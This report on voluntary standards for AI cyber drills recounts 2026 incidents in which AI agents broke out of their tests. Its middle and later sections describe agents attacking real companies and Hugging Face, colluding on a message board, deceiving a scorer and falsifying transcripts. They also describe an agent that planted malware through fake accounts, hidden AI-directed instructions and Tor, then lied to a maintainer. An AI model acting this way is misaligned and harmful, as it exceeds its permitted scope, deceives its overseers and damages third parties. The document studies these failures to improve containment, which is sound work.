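# Voluntary standards for cyber drills that test AI systems

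## What a cyber drill is, and what changes when an AI system takes part

A cyber drill is an organised exercise in which participants attack or defend computer systems so that others can learn how well they do it. Armed forces, banks and power companies ran such exercises long before anyone used an AI model as the attacker. Government institutes and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) now run drills of this kind. They connect a model to software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal, which makes it an AI agent, and tell it to break into a network. In 2026 several of these tests reached the systems of real companies, and developers, testing firms and US agencies began discussing voluntary standards for running them.

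To learn whether a model can hack, someone has to let it try, and the attempt can itself do harm. Asking the model questions is safe but reveals little about whether it can complete an attack. Testing it on a realistic target reveals much more, but mistakes can do more damage. The main test suite in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, uses real systems; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If the target is a copy of a widely used product, an attack that works in the laboratory will probably work outside it too, so even a well-contained test can leave its organisers with a dangerous attack.

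Developers take the risk because they have committed to basing decisions on the results. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Most of these frameworks use two thresholds: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an attack from end to end without human involvement. A model that crosses either threshold is supposed to get additional safeguards. Meta's first cyber threshold is the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice in security. It is hard to see how anyone could test for that without building such a network and letting the model attack it.

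### Kinds of exercise, and what they are for

Emergency planners in the United States take their terms for exercises from the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It separates exercises that people talk through from exercises that they act out. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and the players talk through its problems as a group, in a "no-fault environment". A drill is the smallest of the acted-out exercises. It checks a single operation or function, usually within one organisation, against an established standard. A functional exercise tests several functions together in real time but mostly simulates the movement of people and equipment. A full-scale exercise actually moves them and often involves several agencies. FEMA tells planners to watch for the safety problems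 that props and special effects can cause in these exercises.

A hospital preparing for ransomware could run four kinds of exercise. In a tabletop, its managers sit in a room and debate whether to pay the ransom. In a drill, its technicians restore one backup against the clock. In a functional exercise, the crisis staff answer a stream of invented messages while the real servers run as normal. In a full-scale exercise, the hospital, the police and the network provider disconnect real machines and move staff around.

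This report uses "cyber drill" more loosely than FEMA uses "drill". Here, a cyber drill is any exercise in which an AI system attacks or defends and somebody wants to learn from the result, from a small hacking puzzle to an attack on a whole simulated company. A test in which an agent works alone through a simulated network resembles FEMA's drill because it is narrow, isolated and scored against a fixed standard. A large difference is that most AI cyber tests examine the attacker and use the network only as a setting, whereas FEMA's exercises examine the people who respond to a simulated flood or attacker.

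People run such drills for at least three reasons, which call for different set-ups. A test of ability measures how much damage a model could do at its best, so the testers remove its restraints. A test of controls checks whether those restraints hold, so the testers leave them in place. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep whatever runs in it away from outside systems. AISI's list of publications also includes work in which its red-teamers attacked the monitors that AI companies use internally. A rehearsal checks whether people notice an attack and know whom to call. A good result for one purpose may be worthless for another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* sensibly excludes the effectiveness of new safeguards, but a reader who sees only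 "the model passed its cyber test" cannot tell what the testers were trying to find out.

### One AI cyber test, step by step

AISI, a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has published enough for an outsider to follow one of its tests from start to finish. It used to rely on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these tasks lack realism, stay fairly simple and represent defensive monitoring poorly. So AISI built cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into a chain of attack. The best known of these ranges is "The Last Ones".

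In this test, the agent has to take sensitive data out of a protected database on an imaginary company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, in which the agent must scout the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs function. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network of four subnets and around 20 hosts, where the agent starts with no credentials. The agent does start inside the network, so the test leaves out the break-in that a real intruder would have to carry out first. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole chain, but this is a judgement rather than a measured time.

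The model being tested is usually a version that the public cannot use. Commercial models run behind cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous use. AISI can switch these off as a trusted partner of the developers. Its *Incident Report* explains that it did so as standard in its cyber tests to find out the most a model could do. This is good methodology because a low score can mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused, or that it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), and the Frontier Model Forum wants testers to establish which. Switching off the filters removes one source of refusals but does not prevent sandbagging.

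A model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software around it, turns that text into commands, runs them and returns the output. The harness for The Last Ones was a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and reasons again, with access to Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes many attack tools. The testers also set a budget of up to 100 million tokens (short fragments of text) a run, and the software condenses the older part of the record so that the agent can keep going. The size of the budget matters a good deal, since AISI found that the strongest models were still making progress when they reached the limit.

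The targets run on virtual machines inside a sandbox, and the drill's designers choose how isolated that sandbox is. In its cyber tests, AISI had routinely given agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

A scorer records which milestones the agent reaches. An automatic scorer can detect that the agent submitted the flag but not how the agent got it, so testers log every command and reply and search the logs afterwards, first with software and then by eye. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The run stops when the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or hits a technical fault; otherwise a person has to stop it.

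Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026 it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had failed to finish, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

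These results do not show that the models could break into a well-run bank, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. This time nobody planted a way in. The imaginary company does sensitive commercial research on three separately administered Windows networks, and the agent's goal was to get the password hash of an administrator on the research network (a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can often use in its place). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*,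 GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that an infrastructure fault did not cut short, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

One substantial caveat is that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or artificial, to respond to an intrusion. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

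Even a carefully built range can have internal boundaries that don't work as its builders expect. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a configuration error in the range's router that let the agents forge connections that seemed to come from inside, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had spent five months on the range, a specialist security company had helped to build it, and the NCSC had helped to review its security design. The range had no internet access, so the error only made the result less precise. A similar error in a range connected to the internet could affect people who have no part in the drill.

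### How an agent differs from a hired tester

A person hired to attack a company's network first signs a contract that a court can enforce, and has a name and a reputation to protect. An AI agent signs no contract, so its limits come from its training, its prompt and what the network physically prevents. In one AISI test, the prompt included instructions to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, a list of the networks in scope and a list of several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI, whose model took part. AISI later acknowledged that it had not told the agents to refrain from using the open internet against others or from manipulating people, which few human professionals would have needed to be told.

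An agent may also misjudge where the exercise ends. Everything it has met during the run is artificial, from the company to the flag, and a real website in the same terminal looks much like the rest. After agents acted against real people and organisations in that test, AISI could not establish when they had understood that their actions were real, because the evidence was mixed. The question matters a great deal for judging the model's character but less for designing the drill, since containment has to work in either case. AISI likewise concluded that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its boundaries.

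AI agents can also work much faster than people. GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. Agents are not always that quick. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, but it worked without sleep, through at least one night when the people in charge had presumably gone home. When an alarm went off in July 2026, AISI ended all runs of the evaluation within an hour. That is fast for human incident response, but an agent working at the pace GPT-5.5 kept on that one task could finish five similar tasks in an hour.

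Agents also run in many copies. AISI's July evaluation consisted of 122 runs across seven models. A supervisor can watch a few human testers and ask what they are doing, but nobody can read dozens of transcripts in real time. A mistake in the set-up can also affect many runs. In a number of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its permitted limits, which is especially risky because a persistent agent may then go beyond those limits.

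### Teams, rules of engagement and deconfliction

Older exercises limit risk mainly by giving people separate roles. A red team attacks, a blue team defends, and a small control team, also known as the white team, knows the whole plan, watches both sides and can stop the exercise. FEMA's doctrine has similar roles. Controllers keep the players within predefined boundaries, and evaluators compare what the players do with what the plans require. All activity takes place between a designated start and end.

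In an AI cyber test, the agent is the red team. The blue team is often missing, as in The Last Ones, or consists of software, as in Zero Energy. The control team is easy to neglect because the score does not depend on it. A test can run for months with nobody monitoring it before something goes wrong. For Zero Energy, AISI separately monitored the agents' actions to keep them within the limits of the test, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* from the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare.

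The control team works from rules of engagement, the written terms of the test. These state the scope (which systems the testers may touch, by what methods and at what times), the forbidden actions, the people to contact and the conditions for stopping. Human testers can work directly from this document, but for an agent someone has to translate it, partly into the prompt and partly into technical limits such as an allowlist, a list of the only outside addresses that the agent's machine may contact. Parts of the rules can be lost in the process. A contractor who has read "do not contact third parties" can be expected to comply, but for an agent a firewall rule is more reliable than the written clause.

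Deconfliction means finding out quickly whether suspicious activity belongs to the exercise or to a real attack. If a defender sees files leaving the network at three in the morning, shutting down the servers over a drill wastes a night and perhaps loses a day's business, but mistaking a real intruder for the drill does far more damage. Defenders usually check with a contact in the control team who can answer within minutes, so the control team must know what its attackers are doing. With dozens of agents, it has to learn this from live logs and from identifying marks such as fixed source addresses. In July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic from one of the institute's testing systems through general monitoring, and the evaluation team had to read back through the agent's activity to learn what it was. Both teams worked for the same institute, whereas a company outside the exercise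 would not know that it was happening or whom to call.

### What makes a standard voluntary

A voluntary standard is a published set of practices that no law obliges an organisation to follow. FEMA's exercise doctrine is an example. It encourages planners to apply its methods and adapt them to their needs, and FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a page of course material, presents the programme as a set of guiding principles. Many fire departments, however, have less choice than this suggests. As Hermann points out in *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, federal grants pay for most major exercises, and grant-funded exercises have to follow the doctrine. A customer's contract or an insurer's policy can also make a voluntary standard a requirement in practice.

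Even without such pressure, a voluntary standard gives people shared terms and a benchmark to use after an accident. But each organisation may interpret it to suit itself, as the developers' own frameworks illustrate. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that "significant" help to an attacker has no settled meaning and that firms have limited agreement on what counts as best practice in security.

The other weakness is that the doctrine can go out of date. FEMA reviews it every six years, or sooner if needed. About eight months passed between the first completion of The Last Ones and the report that two models had solved Zero Energy. A standard for AI drills that prescribed particular tools or network settings would probably be out of date before its first review, but a rule about who watches the agents and who has the authority to stop them could last much longer.

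## The 2026 tests in which AI models broke into real companies

Between April and July 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for frontier developers, ran machines that should have been offline but had an open internet connection, and models treated real targets as part of the exercise and attacked them. More careful preparation would probably have prevented these cases. OpenAI had closed the connection in its own test, but its agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen several warnings before the attack and had let the tests continue.

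### An open connection at Irregular

According to Irregular's post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a job typically involves at least thousands of simulated attacks across several models, with results due in 48 to 72 hours. In one of Irregular's more elaborate scenarios, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company. The model has to scout the employer's systems, find and use private keys, and take data out of a production database without attracting attention.

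Irregular's engineers gave this imaginary company a name they believed nobody used. They normally check for clashes with real domains, but this time they missed a little-known one. The instructions listed the internal addresses where the model should find its target, and in nearly all runs the model kept to those addresses. In a few runs, usually after hundreds of steps, it targeted the real domain instead.

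Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the damage. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. In all six, Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, and had set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

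Four of the six runs hit a real company that shared its name with the simulated target. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious harm of the three incidents.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident in a different scenario. It found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which told them to install a software package that did not exist. Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 had never looked for and did not know existed. The company routinely installs new packages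 to scan them for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from the scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's web application. None of this took much skill, as Claude relied on weak passwords and similarly basic flaws throughout.

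The other developers have released less information. OpenAI described one affected website, which its model mistook for the fictional target. The model got in through what appeared to be a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for running the site. Meta also announced a case, which an Irregular spokesperson attributed to the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Google's Gemini broke into three companies. It guessed the passwords in one case and found working ones in a public database in the other two, as TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports.

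These accounts add up to seven organisations, plus any that Meta's model reached. The real number may be lower, since Irregular wrote that several of its customers' models had targeted the same domain. Irregular did not publish a total. The Record reported in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that security experts criticised Irregular's post-mortem for leaving key questions unanswered.

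Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but its customer Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents arose in a different scenario, and two of them had nothing to do with a shared name. The open connection better explains the whole group, while the name clash only gave some of the models an obvious place to go.

| Developer | Break-ins | Discovery | Notice to victims | Notice to government | Publication |
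|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one of three still unreached on 30 July | None mentioned | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Date not given | 29 July, from Irregular | By 4 August | None mentioned | 4 August |
| Meta | Date not given | Late July, from Irregular | Date not given | Unknown | By early August |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | Date not given | Unknown | 18 September |

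### Why nobody noticed for months

Anthropic's first incident happened in April, but nobody discovered it until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

The incidents were also rare. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, and Irregular reported a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But testers run so many simulations that even low rates can produce several break-ins. A firm that ran 5,000 simulations on each of ten models could expect five at Irregular's upper limit.

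Irregular's other explanation is that ordinary monitoring tools work poorly in hacking tests because they look for signs of an attack, and nearly everything a model does in such a test is an attack. Separating the permitted attacks from the others requires information about the design of the particular test. This is a fair point about reading transcripts, but it matters less for network traffic. In a test that should be offline, any connection to an outside address is wrong, so an alarm could have flagged it without assessing the model's behaviour. Anthropic conceded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

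The accounts differ on what mistake left the connection open. OpenAI called it a misconfiguration. Anthropic used that word too, but also blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular wrote that the access was unintentional, but argued that controlled internet access is sometimes essential for a realistic test. Competent engineers at both companies could still have made this mistake if each company relied on the other to know how the machines were connected.

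### Which models stopped

Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, but it continued each time. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026. The internal research model stopped after it noticed that the computer it had broken into was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge.

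"In all three of these instances, the model stopped," Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. OpenAI did not report that its model stopped.

Anthropic suggests that its more advanced models may respond more appropriately, since only the newest of the three stopped, but it warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. The warning deserves more weight than the suggestion because the three models faced different scenarios and found different evidence that their targets were real. Both the research model and Gemini stopped only after they had broken into someone's system, so stopping limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

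The models' conduct is harder to judge because the prompt falsely told them they were offline, which gave them a reason to explain away signs of the real internet. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. That seems right for the early part of most runs, but less so for Opus 4.7 after it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic also criticised the lengths Mythos 5 went to, such as trying to raise money for a phone number so that it could open an email account.

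### Google's silence

Anthropic published its account three days after notifying the victims, and OpenAI published its own six days after hearing from Irregular. Google heard about its case in late July, but the public didn't learn of it until the *Wall Street Journal* reported it on 18 September.

Adkins gave no reason for the delay in the statement as TechRadar and TechCentral.ie quote it. She said that Google had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with its testing partner on changes. Irregular came closest to justifying the delay. Its spokesperson told CNBC that the case "does not represent a materially separate incident", according to TechRadar. On this view, another announcement would have added little, because Anthropic had already disclosed the fault on 30 July, Irregular had fixed it, and the victims knew.

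The press was less forgiving. In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accused Google of having kept the matter quiet for months. The critics have the stronger argument, even though Google had known for only about seven weeks. Irregular counts incidents by their cause, which is sensible for an engineer with one fault to repair but little help to anyone who wants to know how many companies AI models have broken into, or whether one developer's models behave differently from another's. Google's case is relevant to both questions, and Google had good news to report on the second.

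The silence also made Irregular's post-mortem misleading. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers, but The Record's article on the post-mortem could name only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as developers that had announced cases.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, with its cyber classifiers switched off. It had trained the research model to be especially persistent and did not intend to release it. From 7 July, OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox. Some reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software.

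Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to write to one another on an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved.

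The agents divided up the work, with one sending out hundreds of assignments and others passing on parts of theirs. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of completing their task, because the results would be useful to the rest. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period soon took part.

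OpenAI described the consequences in a technical report in August. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the production machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also misused an account on a third company's storage platform and took over an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal was running. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

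The intruders' speed and number also made the clean-up harder. Hugging Face had to reconstruct around 17,600 logged events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their guardrails could not distinguish a defender investigating an attack from an attacker. It then switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own hardware. This also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company.

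### What the agents were after

The first explanation was that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions and might not have considered this cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

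Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They held the flags back because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They set out to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI used no such scorer, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

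This second account has much better evidence about motive. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, whereas Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. The transcripts show that agents recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the others, which undermines the charitable reading in Fortune.

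The investigation has serious weaknesses, most of which the investigators acknowledge. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment. OpenAI chose the period under review and could redact confidential material, but the investigators took no payment from OpenAI and wrote that they had mentioned every important redaction.

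The test's design contributed to all this. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have not been solved by any model. These make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators think that 30 to 40% of the tasks may be impossible. Persistent agents with large budgets turned to cheating instead of giving up on them. Removing impossible tasks would help, but testers cannot easily distinguish them from tasks that are just too hard for today's models.

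The instructions probably mattered as well. OpenAI later reran the test with the system prompt and software it uses in its products, and the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The experiments are preliminary, but they suggest that testers could switch off the filters that hide a model's ability while keeping clear instructions about where it must not go.

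### Warnings and response at OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw agents using the software service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

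On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and took it down. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

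The monitoring worked, at least in part. People saw the alarms, investigated them and in one case repaired the damage. But they seem to have treated each episode as a technical fault in one service, even though the same agents were about to start again on the same impossible tasks.

Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by shutting the agents out. The attack had already slowed because many agents, including its main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI stopped them on purpose.

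On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It began to suspect its own agents only after a new alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of the company's own data stores.

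On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on the third company's platform. Two of the credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. This was a hard case for deconfliction because, although Hugging Face had a clue to the attacker's identity, nobody had told it that a test was under way, and the people running the test did not know that it had spread outside their own systems.

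| Step | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Event | Agents reach the internet on 8 July and compromise Hugging Face's production systems on 11–13 July |
| Discovery | Hugging Face shuts the agents out on 13 July; OpenAI receives an alarm on 19 July and makes the connection on 20 July |
| Notice to the victim | 20 July |
| Notice to government | Hugging Face reports the attack to law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI's report mentions no notice of its own |
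| Publication | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July; technical report and outside investigation on 26 August |

OpenAI published quickly once it knew, but its first statement needed correcting. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company called the more capable of the two models a pre-release model. In August, OpenAI described it as a research prototype that it had never meant to release. An early notice with a few errors is much more useful to a victim than an accurate one five weeks later.

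### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts and to check its vendors' environments more rigorously. It also opened talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model. It is barring high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and enforcing the rule with two separate layers of network controls. For tests by outside firms, OpenAI said it would review how the parties agree on scope, isolation, monitoring, stopping conditions and incident notification.

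OpenAI now has automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions during tests, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

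An hour would have been fast enough against agents that took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face. OpenAI claims that the new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it already knew the details of that incident, and catching the next one will be harder. The main problem in June was that responders examined the alarm and decided to let the run continue, so the rule about pausing matters more than the 30-minute target. The 27 June alarm was real, so the new rule would have required the staff on call to pause the run.

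Irregular disabled the faulty scenario, reviewed its logs and expanded its manual review of what models do during tests. It set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and it is preparing a white paper on good practice. It also wants to recheck fictional names before every run, since somebody could register a matching domain after the scenario is written. Testers could avoid this problem by using reserved domain endings such as ".test", which nobody can register, but this would make it easier for a model to detect that the target was fictional.

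### A configuration record for every run

Irregular also plans to work with its customers on a clearer process for documenting the set-up, assumptions and parameters of each challenge. It says the process is meant to prevent misunderstandings before a test. If testers kept such a record for every run, investigators could also use it to trace a fault afterwards.

Anthropic had to search 141,006 runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. With a reliable record of each run's network settings, it could have read the runs with an open connection first. When Irregular discovered the name clash, similar records would have let it look up every customer whose models had faced that scenario.

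A useful record would identify the model, the prompt, the safeguards that were switched off, the systems in scope and the person with authority to stop the run. It would also state which outside addresses the agent's machine could reach. Anthropic and Irregular both believed their machines were offline, so a form completed from memory would have repeated the mistake. Somebody has to check this on the machine itself, for example by having a script try to contact an outside address just before the run begins.

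In OpenAI's case, a check at the start would have correctly shown that the agents had no direct internet access, but they later found a way out. Testers would have to repeat the check while the agents were working. They would also have to store the results where the agents could not alter them, because OpenAI's agents put a lot of effort into falsifying their own transcripts.

The records would still belong to companies that compete with one another and may face claims from the victims. Irregular has asked for a framework for sharing forensic evidence, such as transcripts, to be agreed before anything goes wrong. The configuration records would be a good place to start, since a list of settings reveals far less about a model than a transcript of its reasoning.

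## Tests run on the live internet by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, whereas Irregular's machines were online by accident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of AISI's agents used that access to target real people and organisations. The most serious attempts failed and AISI found no real-world harm, a much milder outcome than that of the Hugging Face breach. AISI also published how many runs it had made, how many went wrong and which models those runs used, so this incident is the best one for estimating how often agents behave this way.

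### What happened in the 122 runs

AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare a new range with an existing one. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to compromise three connected networks and retrieve a final flag. As usual in its cyber tests, AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

Afterwards, AISI searched all the runs with software and had experts read transcripts. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

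The agents were free to download tools but had permission to attack only the simulated networks. OpenAI explains that AISI classed two actions by its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and the task did not require them. In one, the model reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it tried to make a server on its own test machine reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for software in the range, but the set-up didn't work. Both actions clearly breached the scope but were much less serious than attacking a stranger, so the total of 19 includes actions that vary widely in severity.

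The worst case involved Mythos 5. It searched the code-sharing platform GitHub for words related to the exercise and found an open-source project that it mistook for part of the range. It then submitted a bug fix containing hidden malware to the project. To get the fix accepted, it created a second account that posed as an independent reviewer, emailed both maintainers under false names, and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the page. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*.

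Sinan Can Demir, an outsider, warned the project's maintainer about the malware, SC Media reported. The agent denied any wrongdoing. It then replaced the malware with a new version while claiming to have fixed an innocent mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The maintainer refused the code.

Odd traffic passing through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, alerted AISI's security staff on 28 July. The agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. AISI ended the runs and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. The detection was partly luck, because the traffic might have looked like any other programmer's if GitHub had let the agent sign up over an ordinary connection.

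AISI notified GitHub before publishing anything. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users it had interacted with. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day, a week after the alarm. AISI also planned an independent review by METR.

The security expert Bruce Schneier approved of the lessons AISI drew, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote more critically on his weblog that he was surprised AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents without classifiers then attacked real targets. AISI concedes much of this, saying it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.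 But an open connection can't fully explain the attacks, since the agents in the other 112 runs took no unsanctioned action that AISI could find.

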